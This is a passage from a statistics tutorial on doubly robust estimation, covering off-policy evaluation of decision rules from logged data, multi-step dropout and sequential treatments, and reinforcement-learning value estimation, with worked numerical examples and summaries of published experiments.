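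Each mother has two potential outcomes, so the analysis needs two values of γ, one for the birth weights that non-smokers' babies would have had if their mothers had smoked, and one for the birth weights that smokers' babies would have had if their mothers had not. Scharfstein and colleagues used clinical judgment to rule out values under which smoking would have raised the average birth weight of non-smokers' babies, or under which not smoking would have lowered that of smokers' babies. Some of the remaining values were still compatible with no effect. They believe that smoking reduces birth weight, because there is strong biological evidence that it restricts the fetus's oxygen supply, but they conclude that the average reduction is probably less than 200 grams.

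## Evaluating a decision rule from logged decisions

Nobody knows every reason why some of the Pennsylvania mothers smoked, so a hidden cause is always possible. A website's log avoids this problem if software picked each advertisement at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded information, because then nothing unrecorded affected the choice.

The site's operator usually has a new rule for choosing among several actions and wants to know what mean reward it would earn. Machine-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A live test would also answer the question, but it exposes visitors to an untried rule and has to be repeated for every new one, whereas one log can serve to evaluate many rules. Here each visitor brings a single decision and the logging policy stays fixed. (Several decisions in a row, or a logging policy that learns, need further methods.)

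### The formula and one logged record

Let π(a | X) be the logging policy's probability of taking action a in context X, as before, and let ν(a | X) be the target policy's probability. The mean reward of the target policy, also called its value, is

V = E{ Σₐ ν(a | X)·m(X, a) }.

The AIPW estimate of it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ ν(a | Xᵢ)·m̂(Xᵢ, a) + [ν(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)/π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)]·(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) }.

The inner sum is the outcome model's prediction, averaged over the actions the target policy might take. The second term is the prediction error on the action actually taken, multiplied by the policy ratio ν/π. If the target policy always takes the same action, the ratio is 1/π when the logged action matches it and zero otherwise, so the estimator reduces to the formula for a single action.

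Suppose a news site can show a visitor one of three articles:

| Article | Logging probability π | Target probability ν | Predicted click rate m̂ | True click rate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Politics | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weather | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The predicted click rate under the target policy is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.23. If the site showed the politics article and the visitor clicked, the policy ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the prediction error is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the score is 0.23 + 2 × 0.70 = 1.63. Without a click, the score would be 0.23 − 2 × 0.30 = −0.37. A click on the sport article would score only 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.39, because the target policy rarely shows sport and the record therefore provides little information about that policy.

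### The procedure

1. When making each decision, record the context, the action and the probability of every available action. Reconstructing the probabilities later is risky, because the software may have changed or another rule may have overridden its choice.
2. Check that the target policy never takes an action that the logging policy could not have taken in the same context.
3. Fit the reward model on separate data, or use cross-fitting.
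4. Score every record, and compute the estimate and its standard error from the scores as before.

If the logging policy could have taken any action that the target policy might take, the policy ratios average 1 over repeated logs. If the site had never shown the weather article to visitors of this kind, the ratios would average 0.7, because the target policy shows them that article with probability 0.3. The scores would look normal, but the reward model's prediction for the weather article would go uncorrected. A site that always shows the article with the highest predicted click rate has this problem with every other article, so the logging policy needs some randomness.

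In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that treating a logging probability as a propensity does not guarantee the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation. If an editor sometimes overrides the software's choice based on information that is not in the log, the recorded probabilities are wrong and the hidden-cause problem returns.

### Why a bad reward model does no lasting harm

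As with a single action, the estimate is unbiased whatever the reward model predicts, provided the propensities are logged correctly. The correction averages Σₐ ν(a | X)·(m(X, a) − m̂(X, a)), which is the true mean reward under the target policy minus the predicted one. In the example, the correction averages 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = −0.04, so the estimate averages 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19, the true click rate under the target policy.

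When the reward is a click, even a good reward model may not improve precision much. For visitors of this kind, the variance of a score is 0.276 with weighting alone, 0.265 with the reward model in the table and 0.253 with a perfect one. Most of the variance comes from randomness in the clicks, which no reward model can remove. If context and action fully determined the reward, a perfect model would eliminate the variance within a context.

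The reward model also reduces bias when the logged propensities are slightly wrong. Suppose the rule's true value is 0.19 and a logging fault makes every recorded propensity a ninth too high, so that the true propensity is 0.9 times the recorded one. Weighting alone averages 0.171, prediction alone averages 0.23, and the combined estimate averages 0.194.

### How errors in the two models enter

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought this estimator to contextual bandits and analysed what happens when both models are off. Written for a target policy that may randomise, as in Dudík and colleagues' longer 2014 paper, the bias is

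E{ Σₐ ν(a | X)·(1 − π(a | X)/π̂(a | X))·(m̂(X, a) − m(X, a)) }.

This is the earlier product of errors, now averaged over the actions the target policy takes. Errors on actions it never takes have no effect. A reward model fitted without regard to the target policy may be accurate for actions the policy rarely takes and inaccurate for those it takes often. This is a particular problem for estimates that rely only on the reward model's predictions.

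Their variance formula is easiest to read for a target policy that always picks one action in each context, with known propensities. Evaluating every quantity at that action, n times the variance is

Var(m) + E(σ²/π) + E{ ((1 − π)/π)·(m̂ − m)² },

where σ² is again the variance of the reward given context and action. The first two parts make up the lowest attainable variance from before, and only the third depends on the reward model. Weighting has the same formula with m̂ set to zero, so AIPW is more precise whenever the model's squared errors, weighted in this way, are smaller than the squared mean rewards. Prediction from a fixed reward model has neither of the last two parts, which explains why it can be very precise and still far from the truth.

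The 2014 paper adds an error bound that holds at any sample size, for rewards between 0 and 1. For example, the estimate is within 0.015 of the truth with probability at least 95 percent when there are 100,000 records, the propensities are known, no policy ratio is above 10, the mean squared prediction error under the target policy is at most 0.16, and the variance in mean reward between contexts is 0.01. A normal approximation with the same limit on the variance would give 0.008, but it requires a sample large enough for normality. Dudík and colleagues expect their bound to be too loose in most settings.

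### Turning classification into a decision problem

Testing such a method requires knowing the true value of the target policy, which a real log doesn't contain. In their 2011 experiments, Dudík and colleagues therefore used nine public classification data sets, in which every example has a known correct label. The context is the example's features, an action is a guess at its label, and the outcome is whether the guess is wrong. To imitate a log, they picked one label uniformly at random for each example and revealed only whether that label was correct.

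They trained a classifier on half of each data set and treated it as the target policy. Its error rate on the other half, computed with all the labels, was the truth to be estimated. A linear model fitted to the first half predicted the losses. They drew 500 simulated logs from each data set and obtained these root mean squared errors:

| Data set | Labels | Examples | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | AIPW |
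|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 8 | 336 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| glass | 6 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| letter | 26 | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| optdigits | 10 | 5,620 | 0.175 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| page-blocks | 5 | 5,473 | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| pendigits | 10 | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| satimage | 6 | 6,435 | 0.174 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| vehicle | 4 | 846 | 0.281 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
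| yeast | 10 | 1,484 | 0.193 | 0.099 | 0.076 |

AIPW beat prediction on all nine data sets. It beat weighting on seven, tied on one and lost narrowly on another, so the abstract's claim that it "uniformly improves" on existing techniques is slightly overstated. The error of prediction was entirely bias, but prediction was still more accurate than weighting on the two smallest data sets, because weighting had so few matching records. The design also suits the methods that use propensities, because the propensities were known exactly and never smaller than 1/26.

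The gain was larger when they estimated the loss of every label for every example and used these estimates to train a new classifier. AIPW had lower error than weighting on all nine data sets with both learning algorithms they tried. On optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, one algorithm misclassified 64 percent of test examples when trained with weighting and 9 percent when trained with AIPW, although the two methods had been equally accurate for evaluating a fixed classifier on the same data. Low variance is probably more valuable in training because a search through many possible rules tends to select those whose estimated loss is low by chance.

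### Portal visits and search results

Dudík and colleagues ran a second experiment on visits to an internet portal, using counts for 3.85 million browser cookies. The true mean was 23.8 visits per cookie. They hid most of the counts, with probabilities that depended on some 5,000 recorded features, and estimated the mean from samples of various sizes. On average, the root mean squared error of AIPW was 13.6 percent lower than that of weighting, and the advantage was greatest in small samples. They assumed the propensities were known and did not report results for prediction alone.

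The 2014 paper adds a real log of 1.2 million search queries. For each query, the search engine had chosen whether to put a web link, a news item or film information in first place. The reward was 1 if the user clicked on the first result, −1 if they clicked on a lower one and 0 otherwise. The paper fits the reward model on the first million records and splits the rest into ten equal subsets, which give ten estimates for each method. The table shows the means and standard deviations of these estimates for two target policies. Values in the first column are relative to the logging policy's true reward, so the correct value is 1. The true reward for the second column is unknown, so its values are relative to the weighting estimate.

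| Method | Logging policy itself | Policy choosing the highest predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0.995 ± 0.041 | 1.000 ± 0.027 |
| Prediction alone | 1.213 ± 0.010 | 1.211 ± 0.002 |
| AIPW | 0.974 ± 0.039 | 0.991 ± 0.026 |

The estimate from prediction alone was 21 percent too high, even though its standard deviation was small. AIPW was hardly more precise than weighting, and its average over the ten subsets was about two standard errors too low. Dudík and colleagues attribute this to imperfect logging, since the recorded probabilities did not always match the real ones because of engineering constraints.

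Evaluating the logging policy on its own log is an easy check. All the policy ratios should be 1, so the weighted estimate is the average observed reward and passes almost automatically. AIPW adds to this average the difference between the reward model's average prediction under the recorded probabilities and its average prediction for the actions actually shown. If that difference is clearly not zero, the recorded probabilities are wrong.

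### Switching to the reward model where ratios are large

Even a correctly logged ratio can be so large that a few records dominate the estimate. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proved a limit on how much a different estimator can help. If contexts hardly ever repeat and there is no consistent reward model, no estimator can beat weighting or AIPW in the worst case by more than a constant factor. However, the constant in their proof is several hundred, and on real data they sometimes found prediction alone much more accurate than AIPW.

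The SWITCH estimator uses the reward model alone for actions whose policy ratio exceeds a threshold τ, and weighting or AIPW for the others. The AIPW version is equivalent to setting the ratios above τ to zero in the correction. SWITCH resembles Tsiatis and Davidian's hybrid for missing outcomes, but adds a rule for choosing the threshold from the data.

The rule minimises the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bias can't exceed the share of the target policy's choices that lie above the threshold. If that share is 3 percent, the squared bias is at most 0.0009. Using that threshold is then worthwhile only if it lowers the variance of a single score by more than 9 with 10,000 records, or by more than 900 with a million. The rule therefore switches less as the log grows, and the estimator approaches AIPW.

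The limit is set as if the reward model were as wrong as possible, which makes the rule cautious. In tests on ten classification data sets, the AIPW version of SWITCH still did better overall than weighting, prediction and standard AIPW. The gains were largest when Wang and colleagues added noise to the rewards. On a data set where the reward model was poor, this version of SWITCH did about as well as standard AIPW.

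### Shrinking the ratios

Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, instead replace each ratio w with a smaller one. They derive two formulas by minimising upper limits on the mean squared error. One makes no assumption about the reward model and leads to clipping, min(λ, w). The other takes the model's accuracy into account and leads to a smooth formula, λw/(w² + λ). In both, λ = 0 gives prediction alone and a very large λ gives AIPW. The effect on individual ratios is quite different:

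| Original ratio | Switching at 10 | Clipping at 10 | Smooth shrinkage, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |

The resulting bias is the average product of the removed part of the ratio and the reward model's error. The analyst must choose λ, the type of shrinkage and the reward model. Su and colleagues estimate the variance and bias of every combination and choose the one with the lowest sum of variance and squared bias. Because a direct estimate of the bias involves the same large ratios that shrinkage is meant to reduce, they also compute two upper bounds on the bias and use the smallest of the three values.

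The experiments covered 108 conditions, combining nine data sets, six logging policies, and rewards with and without noise. The recommended version did better than the existing methods in most of them. A more cautious version, which adds two standard errors to each bias figure, was best when rewards had no noise but much worse when they did. Clipping won more often with a fitted reward model and smooth shrinkage won more often without one, which is the opposite of what the derivation suggests, so it makes sense to let the selection procedure try both.

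The usual standard error does not account for any bias from switching or shrinking. Reporting the unmodified AIPW estimate alongside the modified one at least shows how much the modification changed the estimate.

### Fitting the reward model for precision

Another option is to keep the ratios unchanged and fit the reward model differently. In *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) choose the reward model that minimises the variance of the final estimate. When the target policy always picks one action in each context, fitting this model is a weighted regression on the records that contain that action, with weights (1 − π)/π².

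The variance formula above weights a prediction error by (1 − π)/π. The log contains the action only a fraction π of the time, so we divide by π again to get a weight of (1 − π)/π² for each record. A record with propensity 0.5 gets a weight of 2 and one with propensity 0.05 gets 380, whereas weights of 1/π would be 2 and 20. A record with propensity 1 gets no weight because AIPW replaces its prediction with the observed reward.

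Unlike switching and shrinking, this method keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as the propensities are known and the reward model is fitted to separate data. The analyst still has to choose the form of the model. With a uniformly random logging policy, the root mean squared error on the pendigits dataset was 0.014, compared with 0.031 for AIPW using a model weighted by the ordinary ratios. On the letter dataset the reduction was smaller, from 0.036 to 0.032.

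Su and colleagues could not confirm this advantage. In their tests of standard AIPW, this way of fitting was as good as the best in 65 of the 108 conditions, while weighting by the ordinary ratio was as good as the best in 90. With shrinkage, this method was as good as the best in 18 conditions, and weighting by the squared ratio was in 62. The disagreement is hard to explain because the two papers used overlapping data sets and similar target policies. Since all these versions are unbiased when the propensities are known, an analyst can compare their standard errors on a separate part of the log and use the most precise one.

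These refinements mostly assume that the logged propensities are correct. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) propose a weighting method that combines the stability of normalised weights with the linearity of plain ones. They report that it outperforms strong alternatives, particularly when the model of the logging policy is wrong.

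### Training language models from preferences

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the same construction to comparisons of two texts. In their data, a language model called the reference policy writes two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. They estimate the probability that people would prefer a new model's response to the reference policy's.

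The reference policy takes the place of the logging policy, and its probability of writing a given response is the propensity. It may be unknown, for example if several models wrote the responses, and then has to be estimated. A preference model ĝ, which predicts the probability that one response beats another, takes the place of the outcome model. Let Z be 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and let w₁ and w₂ be the new model's probability of writing each response divided by the reference policy's. The score is

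(average predicted chance that a new response beats each recorded one) + ½·(w₁ − w₂)·(Z − ĝ),

where ĝ is the prediction for the recorded pair. Suppose the average in the first part is 0.55, the preference model gave the first response a 0.6 chance of winning, and it did win. With ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.55 + ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.75. The second ratio has a minus sign because a win for the first response is a loss for the second.

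The bias again depends on the product of the two models' errors. Xu and colleagues checked this on generated film reviews, where the true preference probability was 0.681. Their wrong preference model returned random numbers between 0 and 1, and their wrong reference policy was a language model without the fine-tuning that the real one had received. The estimate's error became small in moderately large samples when at least one model was right, but was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong.

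To train a model, they maximise this estimate minus a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy. They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, where the available reference policy was known to be inaccurate. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred their model's summaries to those of seven competing methods in 57.5 to 98.5 percent of comparisons. On general instructions outside the training data, their model did about as well as methods designed to cope with mislabelled preferences and better than the others.

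The ratios are a weak point in this application because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so small differences between two models can multiply into an enormous ratio. Xu and colleagues clip the ratios during training, so a correct reference policy no longer fully compensates for a wrong preference model.

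## Decisions and dropout over several steps

Probabilities also multiply when patients can drop out of a study at several visits, or when a policy makes several decisions in a row. Suppose a patient has a 0.8 chance of returning for the second visit and, if they do, a 0.5 chance of returning for the last. The chance of completing the study is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a patient who completes it gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

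### Dropout over two visits

Imagine 1,000 patients who look alike at the first visit. Of these, 200 drop out and 800 attend the second visit, where half are well and half are unwell. Their health then affects who returns for the last visit, when a doctor records whether they have recovered:

| Health at second visit | Patients | Chance of returning | Completers | Recovered | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
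| Well | 400 | 0.8 | 320 | 240 | 1.5625 |
| Unwell | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 2.5 |

The recovery rate among the 520 completers is 320/520, or 0.615. This is too high, because unwell patients were more likely to leave. Weighting raises the 240 recoveries to 375 and the other 80 to 200, which gives 575 in 1,000, or 0.575.

The single-step formula could not make this correction because the first-visit records do not explain why unwell patients left later, and the second-visit records, which do, are missing for 200 patients. The analyst therefore assumes missingness at random one visit at a time, which means that, given everything recorded so far, whether a patient returns for the next visit does not depend on anything still to be measured. In the example, the 200 early dropouts would then also have been half well and half unwell, with the same recovery rates. Positivity now requires the chance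 of returning to stay above some fixed positive number at every visit.

### Regressing backwards from the last visit

An outcome model can also work one visit at a time. Among completers, the recovery rate is 0.75 for well patients and 0.4 for unwell ones. Applying these rates to all 800 people at the second visit gives an average prediction of 0.575. Since everyone looked alike at the first visit, 0.575 is also the prediction for the 200 who never came back.

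The doubly robust score combines the two approaches, with one correction for each visit at which a patient can be lost. Let R₂ and R₃ be 1 if the patient attends the second and last visits, let π̂₁ and π̂₂ be the fitted chances of returning after the first and second, and let m̂₁ and m̂₂ be the predictions from the records up to those visits. The score is

m̂₁ + (R₂/π̂₁)·(m̂₂ − m̂₁) + (R₃/(π̂₁·π̂₂))·(Y − m̂₂).

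A patient who never returned scores 0.575. An unwell patient who completed the study and recovered scores 0.575 + 1.25 × (0.4 − 0.575) + 2.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.856.

Bang and Robins obtain the same kind of estimate from ordinary regressions:

1. Fit a model for the chance of returning after each visit, and multiply the fitted chances to get each patient's cumulative probability of staying.
2. Among completers, regress the outcome on everything recorded up to the second visit, plus the inverse of the probability of reaching the last visit (1.5625 or 2.5 in the example).
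3. Use this regression to predict the outcome of everyone who attended the second visit, including those who then left.
4. Among the people who attended the second visit, regress these predictions on the first-visit records, plus the inverse of the probability of reaching the second visit (1.25).
5. Use the second regression to predict for everyone, and average.

With more visits, step 4 is repeated for each earlier visit, back to the first. As in the single-step version, the extra covariates make the corrections in the score zero, so the average prediction is already the doubly robust estimate.

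Bang and Robins tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated studies of 500 people, with a true mean of 11. About 33 percent of people had no second-visit measurement and 70 percent had no final outcome. The last column below combines the average error and the variance.

| Estimator | Average error | Variance | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, correct models | 0.02 | 10.31 | 3.21 |
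| Weighting, wrong models | −3.31 | 5.10 | 4.01 |
| Regression, correct models | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| Regression, wrong models | −4.82 | 3.34 | 5.15 |
| Doubly robust, both correct | 0.02 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| Doubly robust, outcome models wrong | −0.20 | 9.79 | 3.14 |
| Doubly robust, dropout models wrong | 0.01 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | −2.24 | 7.82 | 3.58 |

The average errors match the theory's predictions, but correct dropout models alone improve the estimate from a single study much less than the second column suggests. With wrong outcome models, making the dropout models correct lowered the root mean squared error only from 3.58 to 3.14, because it reduced bias but increased variance.

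### When treatment changes what happens next

Sequences of treatments raise a further difficulty, which *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) illustrates with HIV. Patients may receive antiretroviral drugs at two times, and doctors measure their CD4 count, a marker of immune health, just before the second. The count affects both the second treatment and survival, so ignoring it confuses the effect of the drugs with the reasons for giving them. But the first treatment affects the count, so comparing only patients with the same count hides any benefit the first treatment brings by raising it. Robins showed in the 1980s that the standard regression method of the time could find an effect where none existed, whether or not it adjusted for such a variable.

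The solution is to average over the distribution the count would have under the treatment being evaluated. Suppose 60 percent of patients treated at the first time have a high count. Suppose also that, with a second treatment, 90 percent of patients with a high count survive and 70 percent of those with a low count do. If everyone received both treatments, survival would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. This calculation is called the g-formula, and regressing backwards is a way to carry it out when the records contain too many variables for a table.

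It relies on sequential randomisation, meaning treatment at each time is as good as random given everything recorded so far. Robins thought of such a study as five randomised trials, one at the start and one for each of the four combinations of first treatment and count. In an observational study, an unrecorded reason for treatment at any one time can bias the result.

### The recursion for policies

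In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards that may depend on many earlier actions, and the context Xₜ at step t is called the state. Let wₜ be the policy ratio ν/π for the action taken at step t. The action value qₜ(x, a) is the expected total reward from step t onwards if action a is taken in state x and the target policy chooses every later action. The predicted state value v̂ₜ(x) is the average of the predicted action values in state x, weighted by the target policy's action probabilities.

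Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that each step is a single decision whose reward is the immediate reward plus everything that follows. They therefore apply the single-decision formula repeatedly, starting from the last step:

V̂ₜ = v̂ₜ(Xₜ) + wₜ·(Yₜ + V̂ₜ₊₁ − q̂ₜ(Xₜ, Aₜ)),

where V̂ is zero after the last step. If later rewards count for less, a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies V̂ₜ₊₁. The estimate of the policy's value is the average of V̂₁ over all records.

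Suppose a news site chooses between two articles by a coin flip on each of two visits, and the reward is the number of clicks. One record looks like this:

| Visit | Target probability of the article shown | Policy ratio w | Predicted state value v̂ | Predicted action value q̂ | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 |

The second visit gives V̂₂ = 0.30 + 1.2 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.08. The first then gives V̂₁ = 0.50 + 1.8 × (0 + 1.08 − 0.52) = 1.508. Writing the recursion out in full shows that it has the same form as the score for dropout:

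0.50 + 1.8 × (0 + 0.30 − 0.52) + 1.8 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.508.

Known ratios make this estimate unbiased. At the second visit, suppose the true click rates are 0.5 for the article shown, where the model predicts 0.35, and 0.2 for the other, where it predicts 0.225. Half the time the site shows that first article, and V̂₂ averages 0.30 + 1.2 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.48. The other half of the time it averages 0.30 + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.225) = 0.28. The predictions cancel in the overall average, which is 0.38, the true value under the target policy (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2). V̂₂ is therefore a noisy but unbiased measurement of what follows the first visit, so the same argument applies to that visit. It extends to any number of steps, as long as the action values come from other data.

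Jiang and Li tested the recursion on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a program has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The records had 100 steps, and the logging policy chose among three actions at random. For all four target policies, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than both ordinary and self-normalised weighting, even though fitting the action values used up part of the data. On a sailing problem, self-normalised weighting did equally well for two of the four policies.

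They also used the estimates to choose new policies for Mountain Car, accepting one only if a lower confidence limit for its value exceeded the current policy's value. The doubly robust version led to much better policies than weighting, because the weighting estimates were too noisy for any policy very different from the current one to pass this test. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, the doubly robust version was about as safe as weighting with 5,000 records.

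### Why long sequences are hard

If the logging policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin flip each time and the target policy always takes the same action, a ten-step record matches the target policy at every step with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each matching record gets a weight of 1,024, and a log of 100,000 records would contain about 98 of them.

Stepwise weighting wastes less, because a reward at the third step needs only three matching actions, which one record in eight has. Rewards at the end remain a problem. The effective sample size for the last step is roughly the number of records divided by the average squared weight, which grows geometrically with the number of steps:

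| Target policy's probability of its preferred action | Average squared ratio per step | After ten steps | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 141 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 6,756 |

Dropout is usually milder. If 90 percent of patients return after each of ten visits, 35 percent complete the study, and each patient who does has a weight of only 2.9.

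Jiang and Li's variance formula shows that a good model of the action values removes the noise from the logging policy's choice of actions, but not the noise from random rewards and state changes, which the formula multiplies by squared ratios. Suppose that in the coin-flip example the only reward is a yes-or-no outcome after ten steps, with even odds whatever happened before. Even perfect action values then leave a standard error of 0.05 with 100,000 records, as if the analyst had seen about 98 outcomes.

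Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can do better when the analyst assumes nothing about how the past affects the future and so treats every distinct history as a separate state. Any improvement requires accepting some bias or assuming more about the process.

The same paper also proposes a variant of the recursion that subtracts the predicted value of the next state. This removes noise from changes of state but adds bias if the model predicts those changes wrongly. The variant was the most accurate method on 22-step records based on a charity's contacts with donors. However, a simulator supplied the true value in that test, and the model's predictions of how donors change were fitted in the same way as the simulator's, so the test was about as favourable to the variant as possible.

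### Normalising the weights and blending in a model

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept some bias. Their weighted doubly robust estimator divides each record's cumulative ratio at a step by the sum of all records' ratios at that step, instead of by the number of records. With a single record, every weight is 1, so the method estimates the logging policy's value. As records accumulate, the average estimate moves towards the target policy's value.

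They prove consistency, even if the action values are wrong, when the logging policies are known and could have taken any action that the target policy might take. In addition, either there is a single logging policy and a finite number of steps, or the cumulative ratios are bounded. Normalising cannot make up for a lack of matching records, though. In the coin-flip example, 61 percent of logs with 500 records would contain no record that matches all ten actions, so the normalised weights for the last step would be undefined.

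In their simulations, this estimator had the lowest error of all the methods that use ratios, often by a factor of ten or more, but a model used alone sometimes had lower error. In one problem, the model was bound to converge to the wrong answer, and its error levelled off while the weighted estimator's kept falling. In another, the model quickly became accurate and had the lower error, because random changes of state left prediction errors that the ratios magnified in the weighted estimator.

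Their second estimator, MAGIC, combines the two by computing a series of estimates that use the ratios up to some step j and the model's predictions from then on. A small j gives low variance but possibly high bias, and a large j does the reverse. MAGIC then averages these estimates, using weights chosen to minimise the estimated variance plus squared bias. Thomas and Brunskill take the bias of each estimate to be its distance from a confidence interval around the estimate that uses the ratios at every step.

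Suppose the model alone gives 0.60 with a standard error of 0.01, the fully weighted estimate is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, and the two are independent. A 50 percent interval around 0.70 runs from 0.666 to 0.734. The model's bias is estimated as the distance from 0.60 to the nearer end of this interval, which is 0.066. Minimising the estimated error gives the model 36 percent of the weight and a blend of 0.664. With a hundred times as many records and the same two estimates, the model's weight would fall below 1 percent. The blend is therefore consistent when the fully weighted estimate is one of the candidates and the cumulative ratios are bounded.

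MAGIC did nearly as well as the better of the two estimators it combines in most of the tests. It beat both in a problem where the state was partly hidden during the early steps and fully visible later, because it could use the ratios early on and the model afterwards. A version that could only mix the two original estimators did relatively poorly. The test problems were small, and Thomas and Brunskill designed several of them to show these differences.

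### Replacing the product with a ratio of visits

Another approach is to assume that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future (the Markov assumption). Most of the product is then unnecessary. To evaluate a reward, the analyst only needs to know how much more often the target policy would produce that state and action at, say, step ten than the logging policy did.

Suppose visitors to the news site are either engaged or bored. The log contains equal numbers of each at every step, but under the target policy about 75 percent would be engaged by step ten. An engaged visitor who gets the target policy's action has a ratio of (0.75/0.5) × (1/0.5) = 3, and a bored one has a ratio of (0.25/0.5) × (1/0.5) = 1. Both ratios are far below 1,024, and half of all records contribute to the estimate at step ten, whatever happened in the first nine steps.

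Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, put these ratios into the doubly robust formula in place of the products and use cross-fitting. Besides the Markov assumption, they require rewards and ratios to be bounded. The estimate is consistent if either the ratios or the action values are estimated consistently, and efficient if both converge at the fourth-root rate. Without the Markov assumption, the lowest attainable variance generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, but under the assumption it grows only polynomially.

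For processes that go on indefinitely, Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, add the assumption that the rules governing rewards and changes of state are the same at every step. A single visitation ratio then replaces the separate ratios for each step. It compares how often the target policy would visit a state, with later visits discounted, to how often the state appears in the log. If γ is the discount factor, r(x) is this ratio and X′ is the next state, the estimate is

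(1 − γ)·(average v̂ over starting states) + average of r̂(X)·w·(Y + γ·v̂(X′) − q̂(X, A)).

It estimates the discounted average reward per step. The error shrinks with the total number of steps in the log, so one very long record can be enough if the influence of the starting state fades over time. If the rules can change over time, no method can solve every case unless the ratios grow more slowly than the discount shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.95 and a ratio that can recur at every step, the ratio must stay below about 1/0.95 = 1.05. If the logged policy took an action half the time, the target policy could take it at most about 53 percent of the time. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) also combines a visitation ratio with a value estimate so that only one of them needs to be correct.

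The methods differ in what they assume and in what has to be right:

| Ratio used | Assumption about the past | Consistent if either of these is right |
|---|---|---|
| Product of policy ratios, plain or normalised | None beyond the recorded history | All policy ratios, or all action values |
| Ratio of states and actions at each step | The current state is enough | All these ratios, or all action values |
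| One visitation ratio | The current state is enough and the rules never change | The ratio for states and actions, or the action values |

Double robustness does not protect against a failure of the Markov assumption. If visitors grow tired of the site and the recorded state does not show it, the visitation ratio and the action values both omit this fatigue, so neither can correct the other. The product of logged policy ratios would still be correct. The visitation ratios also have to be estimated even when every logging probability is known, so the resulting estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

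### Estimating the visitation ratios

A visitation ratio is harder to estimate than a propensity because no record contains an example of it. The ratio must satisfy a balance equation, in which discounted visits to a state come either from starting there or from moving there from the previous state. Many earlier methods search for such a ratio by using a second set of functions, called critics, to test whether the equation holds. Their guarantees require a set of critics rich enough to detect any violation.

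van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, solve the equation by repetition instead. Suppose that half the visitors start engaged, that under the target policy an engaged visitor stays engaged with probability 0.9 and a bored one becomes engaged with probability 0.3, and that γ is 0.9. If s is the current guess at the engaged share of discounted visits, the next guess is

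0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9·s + 0.3·(1 − s)).

The guesses start at 0.5, rise to 0.59, 0.64, 0.66 and so on, and settle at 0.70. Dividing by the share in the log gives a ratio of about 1.4 for engaged visitors and 0.6 for bored ones. With many states, the method fits each new set of ratios with an ordinary learner such as boosted trees or a neural network.

Each exact round provably multiplies the distance from the true ratio, measured by relative entropy, by at most γ. Fitting preserves this progress as long as the learner can represent the true ratio. The usual method for fitting action values is also iterative, but it typically needs the stronger condition that the learner can represent the result of every update. The resulting ratios can be used in a doubly robust estimate whose error bound again has a product form.

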